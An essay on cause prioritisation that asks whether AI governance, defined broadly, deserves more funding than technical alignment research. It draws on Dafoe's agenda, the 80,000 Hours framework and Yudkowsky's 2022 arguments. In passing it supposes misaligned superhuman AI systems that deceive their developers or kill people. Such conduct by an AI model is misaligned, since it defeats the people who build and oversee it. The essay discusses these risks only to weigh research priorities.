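# Does the breadth of AI governance make it a higher priority than AI alignment?

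## What the nesting claim says, and what a claim about priority has to show

AI alignment is the technical problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers or users intend. The problem exists because engineers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and what a system learns to pursue may differ from what the engineers had in mind. Alignment researchers look for training methods that narrow this gap and for tests that detect it, for example by searching a model's internal computations for signs of deception. AI governance, in the ordinary use of the phrase, is a different kind of work that deals with laws, public institutions, rules inside companies, treaties and public opinion. Drafting a licensing law for AI developers is one example.

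"AI governance" also has a much wider sense, which covers everything humanity must do to handle advanced AI well. One of those things is making the systems do what people intend, so governance in this sense contains alignment. The usual starting points for this definition are a 2018 research agenda and a 2020 essay by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. *AI Governance*, Gyrodiot's entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum on AI risk, briefly describes the field as the study of how society at large can benefit from increasingly powerful AI, and calls technical alignment a necessary step towards that goal but "by no means sufficient". The nesting claim is that alignment is one subproblem within governance.

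Writers switch between the wide and narrow senses of governance, sometimes within a single document. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, defines its field through "norms, policies, laws, processes, and institutions", which is close to the narrow sense. It then sorts research by the "parameters" of the governance challenge and lists the difficulty of the alignment problem as one of them. A careful reader will take this to mean that people who make AI policy need to know how hard alignment is, but it could be misread as saying that alignment research is a branch of governance.

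"Alignment" can also have a broad meaning. Matuschak's *AI alignment* uses the technical meaning, a system that does what its operator would intend, and says that aligned AI would still pose terrible risk. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes "aimability" for making a system do what its developer or user wants, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. *Aligned with Whom*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, draws a similar distinction between "direct" alignment, which concerns the goals of whoever operates the system, and "social" alignment, which concerns the effects on everybody else and needs governance to mediate conflicts between individual and group goals. In the social sense, alignment includes much of governance, so one could reverse the nesting argument.

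None of this is a mistake. BlueDot Impact's course reading *What is AI alignment* acknowledges that there is no strict consensus on which name belongs to which idea. *The problem with the word alignment* questions the boundary itself, criticising the assumption that the technical problem of aligning an AI to some set of values can be fully separated from the governance problem of choosing the values. If the criticism is right, some projects will fall on both sides of the line however carefully one draws it. The line is still good enough for funding decisions, since a donor can usually tell a machine-learning laboratory from a lobbying organisation.

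### From containment to priority

The definitions matter mainly because careers and grants follow the categories. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggests that the choice of problem area may be the biggest factor in how much good a person does through work. *Strategic Cause Selection*, from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), takes a similar view of donors, whose most important decision it considers to be which causes to fund. Such advice treats problems as entries on a list. A graduate who could go into either computer science or law has to choose between "AI alignment" and "AI governance", and may well conclude that governance is the bigger problem after learning that it contains alignment.

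Written out, the inference runs like this:

1. AI governance is everything humanity must do to handle advanced AI well.
2. One thing humanity must do is solve the technical problem of alignment.
3. So governance contains alignment, and at least as much is at stake in governance as in alignment.
4. Where more is at stake, the next dollar or the next researcher does more good.
5. So governance should get more of the next money and people than alignment.

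The last line is a priority claim, a claim that one kind of work should get more of any additional money or people. By that point, the meaning of "governance" has changed. If the word kept its wide sense throughout, governance would include alignment by definition. But the conclusion would then recommend more resources for the whole field, and a foundation could follow it by giving every extra dollar to alignment research. That conclusion would not help a donor choose between a laboratory and a policy institute.

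If "governance" instead has its narrow sense throughout, the conclusion is substantive, since it favours lawyers, diplomats and campaigners over machine-learning researchers. But governance in that sense does not contain alignment, because no statute or treaty includes a method for training a model to be honest. The argument therefore persuades only a reader who takes "governance" broadly in the premise and narrowly in the conclusion.

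A defender of governance's priority could drop the claim that governance contains alignment and argue that it influences alignment instead. Policy work can win public money for alignment research or compel companies to do more of it, so a policy institute may advance alignment without employing any alignment researchers. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much alignment research a given campaign would bring about and how good that research would be. Those are empirical questions, and the definition of governance doesn't help answer them.

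### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Even with the meaning of "governance" fixed, the inference from breadth to priority requires that larger stakes make the next dollar more effective. People who choose causes professionally have thought about this step for more than a decade. They care about the marginal return, which is the good done by the next unit of money or labour, not the size of the whole problem.

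In an early statement, *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that donors list all the causes they might work on and choose by a combination of "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". He knew of no established philanthropist who did so explicitly. Pablo's (2022) bibliography on the Effective Altruism Forum lists further posts by Karnofsky from 2013 and 2014. Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, a December 2014 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a mathematical meaning to the idea that some problems are more tractable than others. Robert Wiblin published the 80,000 Hours version in April 2016.

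That version has three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Solvability, which other writers call tractability, is the fraction of the remaining problem that a doubling of the present effort would solve. Neglectedness concerns how much money and labour already goes into the problem, with less counting in its favour. The factors multiply:

good per extra dollar = (good ÷ fraction of the problem solved) × (fraction solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

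The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the marginal return. The stakes affect only the scale term. Work on an enormous problem can still have a poor return if the problem is already crowded or nobody knows how to make progress on it.

In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024), Emily Oehlsen, then managing director of Open Philanthropy, describes a grant-maker that moves money to wherever an additional dollar would do more good, until the marginal returns are equal. She compares malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, with childhood cancer. Preventive malaria drugs cost between 5 and 6.50 dollars per child per year. The grant-maker would start with malaria, fund the cheapest opportunities first, and continue until the last malaria dollar saved no more children than a dollar for cancer treatment would. Both causes might then get money, with malaria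 getting much more. Oehlsen regards scale, neglectedness and tractability as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate is too difficult or too prone to error, so a donor who can estimate the return directly has little need of them.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* challenges the framework's inference from "few people work on this" to "one more person would do a lot". The usual defence is that returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first. But this only means that, within each cause, extra spending does less good as total spending rises. Extra spending in a crowded cause could still do more good than the same amount in a neglected one. The criticism is sound as far as it goes, and it applies to any ranking of governance and alignment based on the number of people in each field.

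Coefficient Giving's experience gives some support to the opposite view, that higher stakes mean higher returns. Over a decade it has come to put significantly more weight on importance relative to the other two criteria, because it found that very large problems can offer better opportunities than the most tractable openings in less consequential areas. This is about the best support there is for inferring returns from stakes. But the funder is comparing distinct problems, whereas on the nesting claim alignment is part of governance. Widening the definition from alignment to all of governance increases the scale, but it also increases the resources already committed, because all spending on alignment now counts as spending on governance. For this reason, 80,000 Hours insists that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem.

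80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones in its framework, so "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health", which contains it. It adds that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. A reader who applied the framework mechanically to the nesting claim might therefore favour whichever part of governance scored best, and that part could be alignment.

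### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, advanced AI carries a 20 percent total risk of catastrophe. Misalignment, meaning systems that pursue something other than what people intended, accounts for 12 percentage points, and misuse, war and similar causes account for the other 8. A donor's next 10 million dollars would remove 0.3 points if spent on alignment research and 0.1 points if spent on policy, so alignment has the better claim to the money by three to one.

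If we swap the two returns, so that 10 million dollars removes 0.1 points through alignment and 0.3 through policy, policy has the better claim by three to one. In both versions, governance in the wide sense contains alignment and the stakes are 20 and 12, so someone who knew only these facts could not tell the versions apart.

The split of 12 points to 8 does not create a presumption for alignment, because alignment researchers are not the only people who can lower the 12. A law that made companies test systems before release might lower it, and so might a treaty that slowed development. The 12 and the 8 divide the risk by its cause, while the 0.3 and the 0.1 divide the reduction in risk by the kind of work that produces it.

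Applying the framework's three factors to the wider field requires adding two invented facts to the original version: the world already spends 200 million dollars a year on alignment and 100 million on policy. Another 10 million increases alignment spending by 5 percent and removes 2.5 percent of a 12-point problem. The same 10 million increases spending on the whole field by about 3.3 percent. If the donor divides it in the existing proportions, two thirds to alignment and one third to policy, it removes about 0.23 points, or roughly 1.2 percent of a 20-point problem. The whole field therefore has the larger scale but the smaller return, 0.23 points against 0.3 for alignment.

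80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points represent a tenfold difference. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems are 4 or more points apart, and considers a gap of 3 or less more of a close call. Stakes of 20 score only about 0.4 points higher than stakes of 12, and even the threefold gap in returns adds only about 1 point. On these numbers, the choice between alignment and policy would be a close call, and the part of the gap that comes from nesting would be too small to distinguish from error in the scores.

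Returns also change as funding grows. Suppose that, in the original version, the second 10 million for alignment removes 0.2 points, the third 0.12 and the fourth 0.08, while the first 10 million for policy still removes 0.1. A donor with 40 million should then give the first 30 to alignment and the last 10 to policy. A priority claim therefore applies to a particular moment and a particular sum, and a donor who arrives after others have given needs to know how much they gave.

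### What breadth can support

A wider field contains every option that its parts contain, so its best option is at least as good as the best option in any one part. In the invented example, the best use of money in wide governance removes 0.3 points whichever version is true, because the donor can choose the better half. A donor confined to alignment removes 0.3 points in one version and 0.1 in the other. This is a good reason to keep the freedom to choose, but it does little to support choosing policy, because the best option in the original version is alignment research.

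The guarantee also covers only the best option, and a donor has to find it. In the original version, a donor who spread 10 million dollars evenly over the field would remove 0.2 points, less than a donor who gave everything to alignment. A wider field has more options to search and more ways to choose badly.

Breadth may also bear on who should oversee the whole portfolio. 80,000 Hours says that an individual can concentrate on one or two areas, while a large group should most likely spread out. Someone in the group then has to work out the ideal allocation across issues, which way the present allocation should move, and where each member has a comparative advantage. A specialist in alignment is badly placed to notice when the return on policy has overtaken the return on alignment. People with a view of the whole field are better placed, provided they understand enough of the technical work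 to judge it. This is an argument for giving a few well-informed generalists the authority to move money. It has no direct bearing on how much policy organisations should receive, and a generalist might reasonably send most of the money to laboratories.

### The opposite shortcut

Difficulty can lower the return on effort, so people who put alignment first can't establish its priority just by arguing that it is the harder problem. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and very few institutes work on its causes, so it looks very promising on scale and neglectedness. But many scientists also believe it is very hard to solve, which 80,000 Hours calls "a major reason against" working on it now, though one that its other advantages could outweigh. Alignment researchers made a different argument in 2022, that alignment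 research is the bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits the result. That is a claim about scarcity, and a hard problem need not be the scarce one.

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a simple model of how the loss comes about, in which spending solves a problem completely once it reaches a critical threshold. In this model, the next 10 million dollars matters only if the threshold lies within it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment has already received 1 billion dollars and that its threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2 billion. The next 10 million then has a 1 percent chance of solving the problem. Solving it would remove 12 points, so the expected reduction is 0.12 points, slightly more than the 0.1 that policy removes in the original example. If alignment is harder, with a threshold equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and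 11 billion, the chance falls to 0.1 percent and the expected reduction to 0.012 points. The stakes have not changed, but the greater difficulty gives policy the better claim by about eight to one.

The model leaves out partial progress, which exaggerates the effect, and it leaves out what other people will do. Cotton-Barratt focuses on the second omission, arguing that to value work on a problem, one has to compare what will happen with and without the extra investment. If AI companies are going to spend past the threshold anyway, the return is low even if alignment is easy, because an outside donor only brings the solution forward a little. So the return can be small both when the problem is so easy that others will solve it and when it is so hard that the extra money gets nowhere near a solution.

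Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against settling on a single figure for such a quantity. If the short and long threshold ranges are equally likely, the expected return is the average of 0.12 and 0.012, or 0.066 points. A donor who first averaged the two ranges, and assumed one 5.5 billion dollars wide, would calculate a return of only about 0.022. That estimate is lower because it leaves out the possibility that alignment is fairly easy, which accounts for most of the expected return. A person can therefore believe that alignment is probably very hard and still have some reason to fund it, because they might be wrong about the difficulty.

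Coefficient Giving's record gives this some practical support. It now puts somewhat less weight on tractability than in its early years, because a problem that looks intractable in the second year of a programme may be tractable by the fifth. It cites its early support for the movement to build more housing, which later won major reforms in New York and California. But that example comes from politics, where circumstances can shift after an election, so it is thin evidence that technical alignment research would become more tractable in the same way.

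## Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and 2020 essay

The wide definition of governance comes mainly from Allan Dafoe, who in 2018 directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe wrote in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that the field was "in its infancy", and he tried to give it structure in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), a long catalogue of questions for scholars. His shorter essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), is closer to a funder's concerns because it deals with how governance research does good. Dafoe does not claim in either work that governance should get more resources than alignment, although one sentence in the agenda comes close.

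### The wide definition and footnote 56

Dafoe defines the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". He gives the example of a leading AI company that expects a push of 6 to 24 months to produce systems with superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion and perhaps AI research itself. The governance problem, for him, is how to prepare for that moment and for all the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI. He uses governance in a wide sense that includes the technical problem, so his questions cover how to build advanced AI safely and how difficult that will be, as well as what to advise companies and governments and how to keep countries from racing each other.

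The agenda's layout also makes AI safety look like a topic in governance to anyone who reads only the contents page. Dafoe divides the field into a "technical landscape", "AI politics" and "AI ideal governance", and AI safety gets a chapter in the first part. He compares the three parts to aspects of building a city. The technical landscape corresponds to trends in the price and strength of steel, politics to the rival interests of developers and residents, and ideal governance to the master plan.

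Footnote 56, on the title of that chapter, corrects this. Dafoe there describes AI safety as a distinct, specialised field, and says that safety and governance can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for the work of building beneficial AI. The chapter summarises only those aspects of safety that matter especially to governance. City planners need to know what steel costs, and nobody concludes that metallurgy is a branch of planning. The agenda therefore contains both senses of governance, the wide one in the introduction and the narrow one in the footnote. (Dafoe's "AI safety" is also somewhat broader than alignment, because it takes in such things as protecting self-driving cars from mass hacking.)

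Pongo, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the difficulty when Dafoe repeated the definition in 2020 (*All of Pongo's Comments + Replies*). The definition seemed to Pongo "synonymous with the AI risk problem in its entirety", and Pongo guessed that the phrase meant all the non-technical work on AI risk. Markus Anderljung, whom Dafoe thanks for his input on the essay, replied that Pongo's version was basically his favourite definition, though he admitted that a negative definition is not very satisfactory.

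Anderljung also gave two reasons for keeping such a broad category. The first was that the problems call for overlapping expertise, so someone who studies how governments developed nuclear weapons learns something useful for more than one of them. Pongo doubted this, since knowing the history of the atomic bomb helps little with inequality. The second was that nobody yet knew which problems within governance were the most pressing, so it made sense to specialise later. This reason is more relevant here, because if the category is broad only because people don't yet know the priorities, its breadth can't be used to determine them.

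Dafoe was equally cautious in 2018. In the preface he tells readers not to expect "strong advice about what work to prioritize", and calls this a deliberate choice. He says he could make recommendations to a particular person, but the research community has a vast range of work to do, and people should specialise according to comparative advantage, interest and insight. Later he does offer a rule, which is to prefer questions that are important, tractable and neglected. He thinks a question is more likely to be neglected if answering it does not directly add to somebody's profit or power. This rule gives mixed results for alignment. Companies earn money from models that follow instructions, so they will fund some alignment research themselves, but they have less reason to study failures that would appear only in much more capable systems.

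In his chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022), Dafoe argues that the field should have an "expansive ambitious scope", commensurate with the challenges. This is advice about which questions to include, and a field that includes many questions can still spend most of its money on a few.

### Are the right institutions enough?

One sentence in the agenda would go a long way towards settling the matter if it were true. Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophic risk:

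- robust totalitarianism, which lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons could make possible;
- war between great powers, for example because AI gives an advantage to whoever strikes first;
- superhuman AI systems that are not fully aligned with human values;
- competition so intense that everyone has to sacrifice what they value in order to keep up.

Dafoe regards all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible. He writes that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them. Without those institutions, he thinks, perhaps only "a technical miracle" would be enough.

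Taken literally, this means that the chance of a good outcome equals the chance of getting the institutions right. Alignment research would then be valuable only to the extent that it helped create those institutions, and additional funding should apparently go to policy.

But institutions could be sufficient against misaligned AI in two different ways. Governments might prevent anyone from building dangerous systems for as long as nobody knows how to make them safe. Or they might get the technical problem solved by funding research and holding back new systems until it succeeds. If they choose research, most of the money goes to alignment researchers. Similarly, a competent space agency may be close to necessary and sufficient for a Moon landing and still spend most of its budget on rockets. Only a lasting ban makes alignment research dispensable, and governments would have to keep up an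 agreement for what might be decades, despite strong commercial and military temptations.

The claim that institutions are necessary also has a problem, because elsewhere in the agenda Dafoe allows that safety may require few resources, in which case the world would not need radical new institutions. The claim still holds if "the right institutions" include ordinary liability law and good engineering habits, and Dafoe does include norms and political arrangements. But then it is true almost by definition, because the right institutions are whichever ones handle the risks, and it doesn't help a donor decide where to give.

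A better argument for breadth is that a single institution may reduce several of the four risks, while alignment research bears directly on only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending $10 million on an agreement to end an AI race removes 0.05 percentage points of risk from misalignment, 0.04 from war and 0.03 from ruinous competition. The total is 0.12, and an analyst who looked only at misalignment would miss more than half of it. This kind of breadth counts because it concerns the effects of a particular project, but some of those effects can be harmful. Dafoe notes that extensive surveillance might make AI agreements verifiable, but he expects it would first shift power towards the authorities who run it. If monitoring the agreement added 0.06 percentage points to the risk of totalitarianism, it would cancel half the benefit.

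### The safety production function

The most useful part of the agenda for questions of priority is section 3.3, on what AI safety implies for governance. Dafoe begins with a "safety production function". Economists use a production function to describe how much output a firm gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Dafoe's version would describe how safe an AI system becomes, given various inputs:

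safety = f(compute, money, talent, evaluation time, limits on the system's actions, its speed, generality and capability, norms and institutions for reporting risks)

Dafoe asks what shape the function has, and in particular whether developers need to spend time or resources early or late in development, but he does not estimate the function itself. Governance produces reporting norms, so even at this stage governance and alignment work are connected.

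Making a system safer may make it slower or weaker, or delay it. Dafoe asks how large this trade-off is, and how much developers gain from a small improvement in performance, either absolutely or relative to their rivals. If both are small, a careful developer loses almost nothing. If either is large, a careful developer loses a lot, and "the governance problem will be much harder to solve". Dafoe thinks that it may then require more extreme solutions.

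Dafoe groups opinions about how technically difficult safety is by how much it would add to the cost of developing the system, in money, time or whatever measure fits best. Safety is easy if modest effort, say 1 to 10 percent of the development cost, reliably prevents catastrophe. It is of medium difficulty if it adds perhaps 10 to 100 percent. It is hard or near impossible if it adds more than 100 percent, possibly much more, and Dafoe likens this case to attempting a Moon landing with a rocket that has never flown. His last category is "We don't know".

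An invented example shows what the bands mean in time. A company needs 24 months to develop a system and is six months ahead of its closest rival. Easy safety work adds one to ten weeks, so the company can do it and still finish first. Medium difficulty adds between ten weeks and two years. The company's lead covers a delay of up to six months, or 25 percent, but beyond that a careful company loses to a careless rival, so someone has to make the rival careful too. Hard safety work adds more than two years, and everyone able to build the system would have to hold back for all of that time. The example assumes the worst case, in which safety work delays the end of the project. It still shows why Dafoe makes the difficulty of governance depend on the difficulty of safety, since the longer safety work takes, the more people a law or treaty has to bind, and for longer.

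Incentives matter as well as technical cost, and Dafoe splits the medium band into four views about them. Optimists think companies already have the right incentives, just as builders have an incentive to make bridges that don't fall down. Others expect incentives to become right after a few accidents lead to consumer pressure, lawsuits or regulation. Dafoe points out that this assumes recoverable accidents will happen before an unrecoverable one. A third group thinks incentives will never be quite right but humanity will muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. Pessimists expect profit, power, misperception and overconfidence to outweigh safety. Dafoe finds their view most likely if reckless development produces no warning accidents and if two years of work on a finished system would be decisive.

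All four groups agree about the cost of safety, but they should spend money differently. If companies already have the right incentives, a donor has little reason to pay for policy work. If the pessimists are right, policy work could be very valuable, because safety is affordable but companies aren't willing to pay for it. So an estimate of how hard alignment is doesn't settle how to divide the money, even within a single band of difficulty.

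Governance is needed most in the hard band, but the return on governance work isn't necessarily greater there, because a treaty that restrains everyone for years is also the hardest kind to get. Alignment research may be the better way to help governments there. A technical advance that cut the cost of safety from 150 percent of the cost of development to 50 percent would relieve them of most of the task. But the research may have no chance unless somebody restrains the race first. Dafoe's scheme captures this dilemma well, but I doubt that anyone could resolve it from the scheme alone.

 

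Finding out how hard safety is would help both governance and alignment work. Dafoe names several arrangements that might depend on the answer, including protection for whistleblowers, a role for AI scientists in decisions, and explicit negotiation over a system's goals. He also asks whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, a technical question whose benefits would be largely diplomatic. If they could, non-experts might find it easier to judge a system, and inspectors could check it without learning as many technical secrets.

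### How the 2020 essay allocates effort

In the essay, Dafoe writes that the optimal allocation of investments "will depend on our beliefs about the nature of the problem". He describes three perspectives, which he thinks are compatible. From the superintelligence perspective, the central danger is an AI agent vastly more capable than people, perhaps arriving quickly through self-improvement. From the ecology perspective, there will be a great variety of AI systems and services, and biological humans might lose their economic place without any one system taking over. From the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even mundane AI could increase inequality, make repression easier or undermine nuclear stability.

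Dafoe thinks that the more a person expects superintelligence to emerge soon and gain a decisive advantage, the more sense it makes to focus on cutting-edge AI and AI safety, and to help the people most likely to build superintelligence. He thinks that the more a person expects diffuse harms, the more broadly they should work, because the opportunities to reduce the risk are also diffuse. His example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change without any single person or company being clearly to blame.

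An invented example shows how forecasts of superintelligence can decide the question. Suppose that the next 10 million dollars for safety work at leading laboratories removes 0.5 points of risk if superintelligence comes soon and 0.05 if it doesn't, while the same sum for a broad policy programme removes 0.1 points if it comes soon and 0.2 if it doesn't. A donor who gives early superintelligence a 10 percent chance should expect the laboratories to remove 0.095 points and the policy programme 0.19. At 30 percent the figures are 0.185 and 0.17, and the laboratories become the better choice above about 27 percent. In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe cited a survey whose median respondent gave AI about a 10 percent chance of surpassing humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25 percent within two. A donor expecting these returns could have favoured the policy programme on such forecasts and switched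 to the laboratories when the forecasts shortened, without changing any definitions.

Even then, the advice to concentrate on leading laboratories supports governance work as well as alignment. Dafoe wants the laboratories to have the best culture and organisation in addition to safety expertise, and companies' internal rules and habits are part of governance in the narrow sense.

### Smoking policy and chemotherapy

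People who worry mainly about human extinction often adopt the superintelligence perspective. Dafoe suspects they do so because it describes the most concrete and direct ways for humans to lose power. He replies that indirect causes can matter just as much. An existential risk factor, a term he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, raises the chance of such a catastrophe indirectly, as a breakdown of trust between countries might. He compares this to cancer, where policies to reduce smoking can do more than investments in chemotherapy.

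The comparison has the right form because it weighs one investment against another. Smoking policy does well in such a comparison because epidemiologists have measured how strongly smoking causes cancer, and because governments know ways to reduce smoking, such as taxing cigarettes. The fact that public health includes oncology is not a reason to favour smoking policy.

Evaluating work on an AI risk factor requires the same two estimates, how much the work reduces the factor and how much the factor adds to the risk of catastrophe. If 10 million dollars lowers the chance of an intense AI race by 1 percentage point, and such a race would add 20 points to the risk of catastrophe, the money lowers that risk by 0.2 points. If the race would add only 5 points, the money lowers it by 0.05. Alignment research that lowered the risk by 0.1 points for the same money would be better than the policy work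 only in the second case. For some of Dafoe's risk factors, such as the effect of social media on democratic deliberation, nobody has a reliable figure for either estimate.

The analogy also leaves out timing. A campaign against smoking prevents cancers decades later but does little for a patient who already has a tumour. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years is closer to that patient's position, and Dafoe's advice for that case is to concentrate on the likely builders. Chemotherapy is also a poor stand-in for alignment research, which aims to prevent the harm before it begins. A closer analogy would compare a smoking campaign with a vaccine that scientists have not yet developed.

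### Substitutes and complements

Dafoe observes that work on safety and work on managing competition between AI developers are sometimes substitutes, because progress on either reduces the need for the other. At other times they are complements, and each makes the other more useful. A better understanding of competition could help safety researchers decide what to focus on, and technical methods of verification could make international coordination easier.

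A simple model shows how much this matters. In it, alignment has a 0.3 chance of success and governance, in the narrow sense, has a 0.1 chance. The model assumes that the two outcomes are independent and that raising either chance by 0.1 takes the same resources. These numbers are illustrative, and Dafoe gives none.

If a good outcome requires both alignment and governance to succeed, its probability is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Raising the probability of success in alignment from 0.3 to 0.4 gives 0.04, and raising it in governance from 0.1 to 0.2 gives 0.06. If either success is enough, the outcome is bad only when both fail, so the probability of a good one is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37. The same increase in alignment then gives 0.46, and the same increase in governance gives 0.44.

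| | Success requires both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Gain from 0.1 more alignment | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Gain from 0.1 more governance | 0.03 | 0.07 |

When success requires both alignment and governance, the money should go to whichever is less likely to succeed, because the value of improving one is proportional to the other's chance of success. When either is enough, the money should go to whichever is more likely to succeed. Swapping their chances of success would reverse both recommendations. A donor who thinks the two cases are equally likely expects either investment to raise the probability of success by 0.05, and so has no reason to prefer one.

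Alignment and governance could plausibly both be necessary, or each could substitute for the other. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that alignment is not enough. If AI generates all the wealth, for instance, humans will have no leverage to ensure they are treated well, and this problem needs a solution before advanced AI arrives. But a government able to stop dangerous AI altogether would not need alignment, and a cheap, reliable alignment method might leave regulators little to do about misalignment. The risks of war and totalitarianism would still remain, so whether one can substitute for the other may depend on the risk.

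The assumption of independence is weak, and Dafoe's own examples contradict it. If managing competition lowers the burden on safety, a policy success also raises alignment's chances. Suppose the same 0.1 step in governance also raises alignment from 0.3 to 0.35. When success in either field is enough, the gain from governance rises from 0.07 to 0.11, which beats the 0.09 from alignment. A spillover of only 0.025 would produce a tie. Spillovers also run in the other direction. If a 0.1 step in alignment raised governance from 0.1 to 0.15, the gain when success requires both would rise from 0.01 to 0.03, matching the gain from governance without spillover. A donor would learn more from estimating these cross-effects than from debating which field contains the other.

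### What the money buys, and the portfolio

Equal cost per step is also a simplifying assumption, and Dafoe gives reasons to think that funding produces value differently in the two fields. He contrasts a "product model" of research, where the value lies in written answers to specific questions, with a "field building model", where it lies mostly in the people the research trains, connects and makes credible. Research on a COVID-19 vaccine fits the product model. For AI governance, he estimates that roughly 80 percent of the value comes from things other than the research product. For AI safety, he expects the product to account for more of the value, but still less than half.

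Dafoe argues that plans made years ahead almost certainly fail. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to foresee the need for global control. But the attempts at control in 1945 and 1946 depended on quarrels between the United States and the Soviet Union, technical details, and the characters of the people in charge. Dafoe argues that it helps at such a moment to have competent experts whom the decision-makers trust.

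The 80 percent is a personal estimate from the director of an institute that trained such experts, and he shows no calculation for it. It also doesn't show which field is more valuable, since it describes how the value divides and not the total. It does suggest that the value of governance spending depends on timing, because young researchers need years to gain standing, and much of the investment comes too late if the crucial decisions are made first. Safety research also gets part of its value from the people it trains, but a somewhat smaller part on Dafoe's figures.

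Given this uncertainty, Dafoe calls for "a broad and diverse portfolio". He wants the field to be closely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking. GovAI's 2020 annual report repeats the premise that people are highly uncertain about the technical and geopolitical nature of the problem. GovAI had a core team of nine researchers at the time.

However, a small donor who wants the greatest expected benefit should give everything to the option that seems best, even if the estimate is uncertain. Apart from diminishing returns, the main reason to split donations is that a small investment can keep expertise available in case circumstances change. That reason matters more to a whole community, which is Dafoe's subject, than to one donor.

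Dafoe also writes that "a diverse portfolio still requires prioritization". He thinks prioritizing has become harder, because a person who gives some weight to most areas has many more options to compare than one who dismisses most of them. To compare options, Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, looks for work that helps, or at least does no harm, according to many different perspectives. He then asks which of it is most neglected relative to its upside, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. His list covers loss of control, concentration of power and engineered pandemics, and opens with accelerating research on alignment and control.

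## The 2022 argument that alignment research is the bottleneck

Dafoe's call for a broad portfolio assumes that policy work can achieve something before anyone has solved alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected that assumption in 2022. He thought governance could at most prepare the world for a technical breakthrough that nobody knew how to produce. That year Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained why many more researchers might not produce it in time.

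### Yudkowsky on governance as the easier problem

Yudkowsky made his case in a comment on *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, a June 2022 post by Jan Kulveit and his colleagues introducing a new team at Charles University in Prague. They called any boundary between two systems with different goals an "alignment interface", such as the one between developers and their AI, or between governments and AI companies. They wrote that most research studies one interface and sets the rest aside. They gave substantial weight to the possibility that problems at different interfaces interact strongly. For example, an AI that is good at modelling and persuading people would probably affect politics and geopolitics even if its makers had aligned it.

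Yudkowsky replied that the interface between developers and a single AI is vastly harder and more lethal than all the others, and different in kind. He called stopping an employee from selling a company's code to China a "horrible" security problem, but said it takes none of the skills needed to build an AI that doesn't destroy the world. He thought nobody had a reasonable plan for building such an AI, and that anybody who did would do best to carry it out and ignore governments, whose support he considered politically out of reach.

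Yudkowsky also argued that people work on governance because they can't see how to make progress on the technical problem, so they move to something that looks "less unsolvable", such as cooperation inside a laboratory or "solemn papers" on AI governance that politicians will ignore. He said that people who understand the technical difficulty keep relatively quiet because they have nothing to propose, which leaves the eager workers who understand it least. He gave no evidence for this account of people's motives. One defender of the Prague group replied that it was strange to call Yudkowsky's position quiet when his writing had a passionate following.

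Even if he was right about the motives, moving to an easier problem can be sensible, because solvability counts in a problem's favour when donors compare marginal returns. The stronger part of his objection is that solving the easier problem would not help, because an AI that nobody can align would kill people however good the institutions were.

In a follow-up, Yudkowsky softened this position a little. He did not object to people working on governance, provided they admitted that it could not succeed without a technical solution. They might still improve the odds by leaving institutions "better placed to handle a technical miracle". (Yudkowsky and his colleagues use "miracle" to mean good luck they did not expect, not necessarily something nearly impossible.) Dafoe had used the same phrase in 2018, writing that without the right institutions, perhaps only a technical miracle would be enough.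 But Yudkowsky thought the world needed one whatever its institutions were like.

Yudkowsky set out his reasons at length in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. He argued that someone has to solve the alignment problem because he saw no way for everyone to retreat to safe, weak systems, and because failure on the first really dangerous try would be fatal. MIRI (2022) noted that the post also explains why he thinks the research community, including MIRI, isn't succeeding.

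A donor who accepts all of this would conclude that alignment is enormously important but that existing researchers can't turn money into progress on it, so the next 10 million dollars might achieve nothing in either field. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also argues that current research is not on track, but it is more hopeful. It says that far fewer people work on the problem than outsiders suppose, and that the problem is solvable "if we get our act together". The shortage of alignment research is a reason to fund it only if something like that last claim is true.

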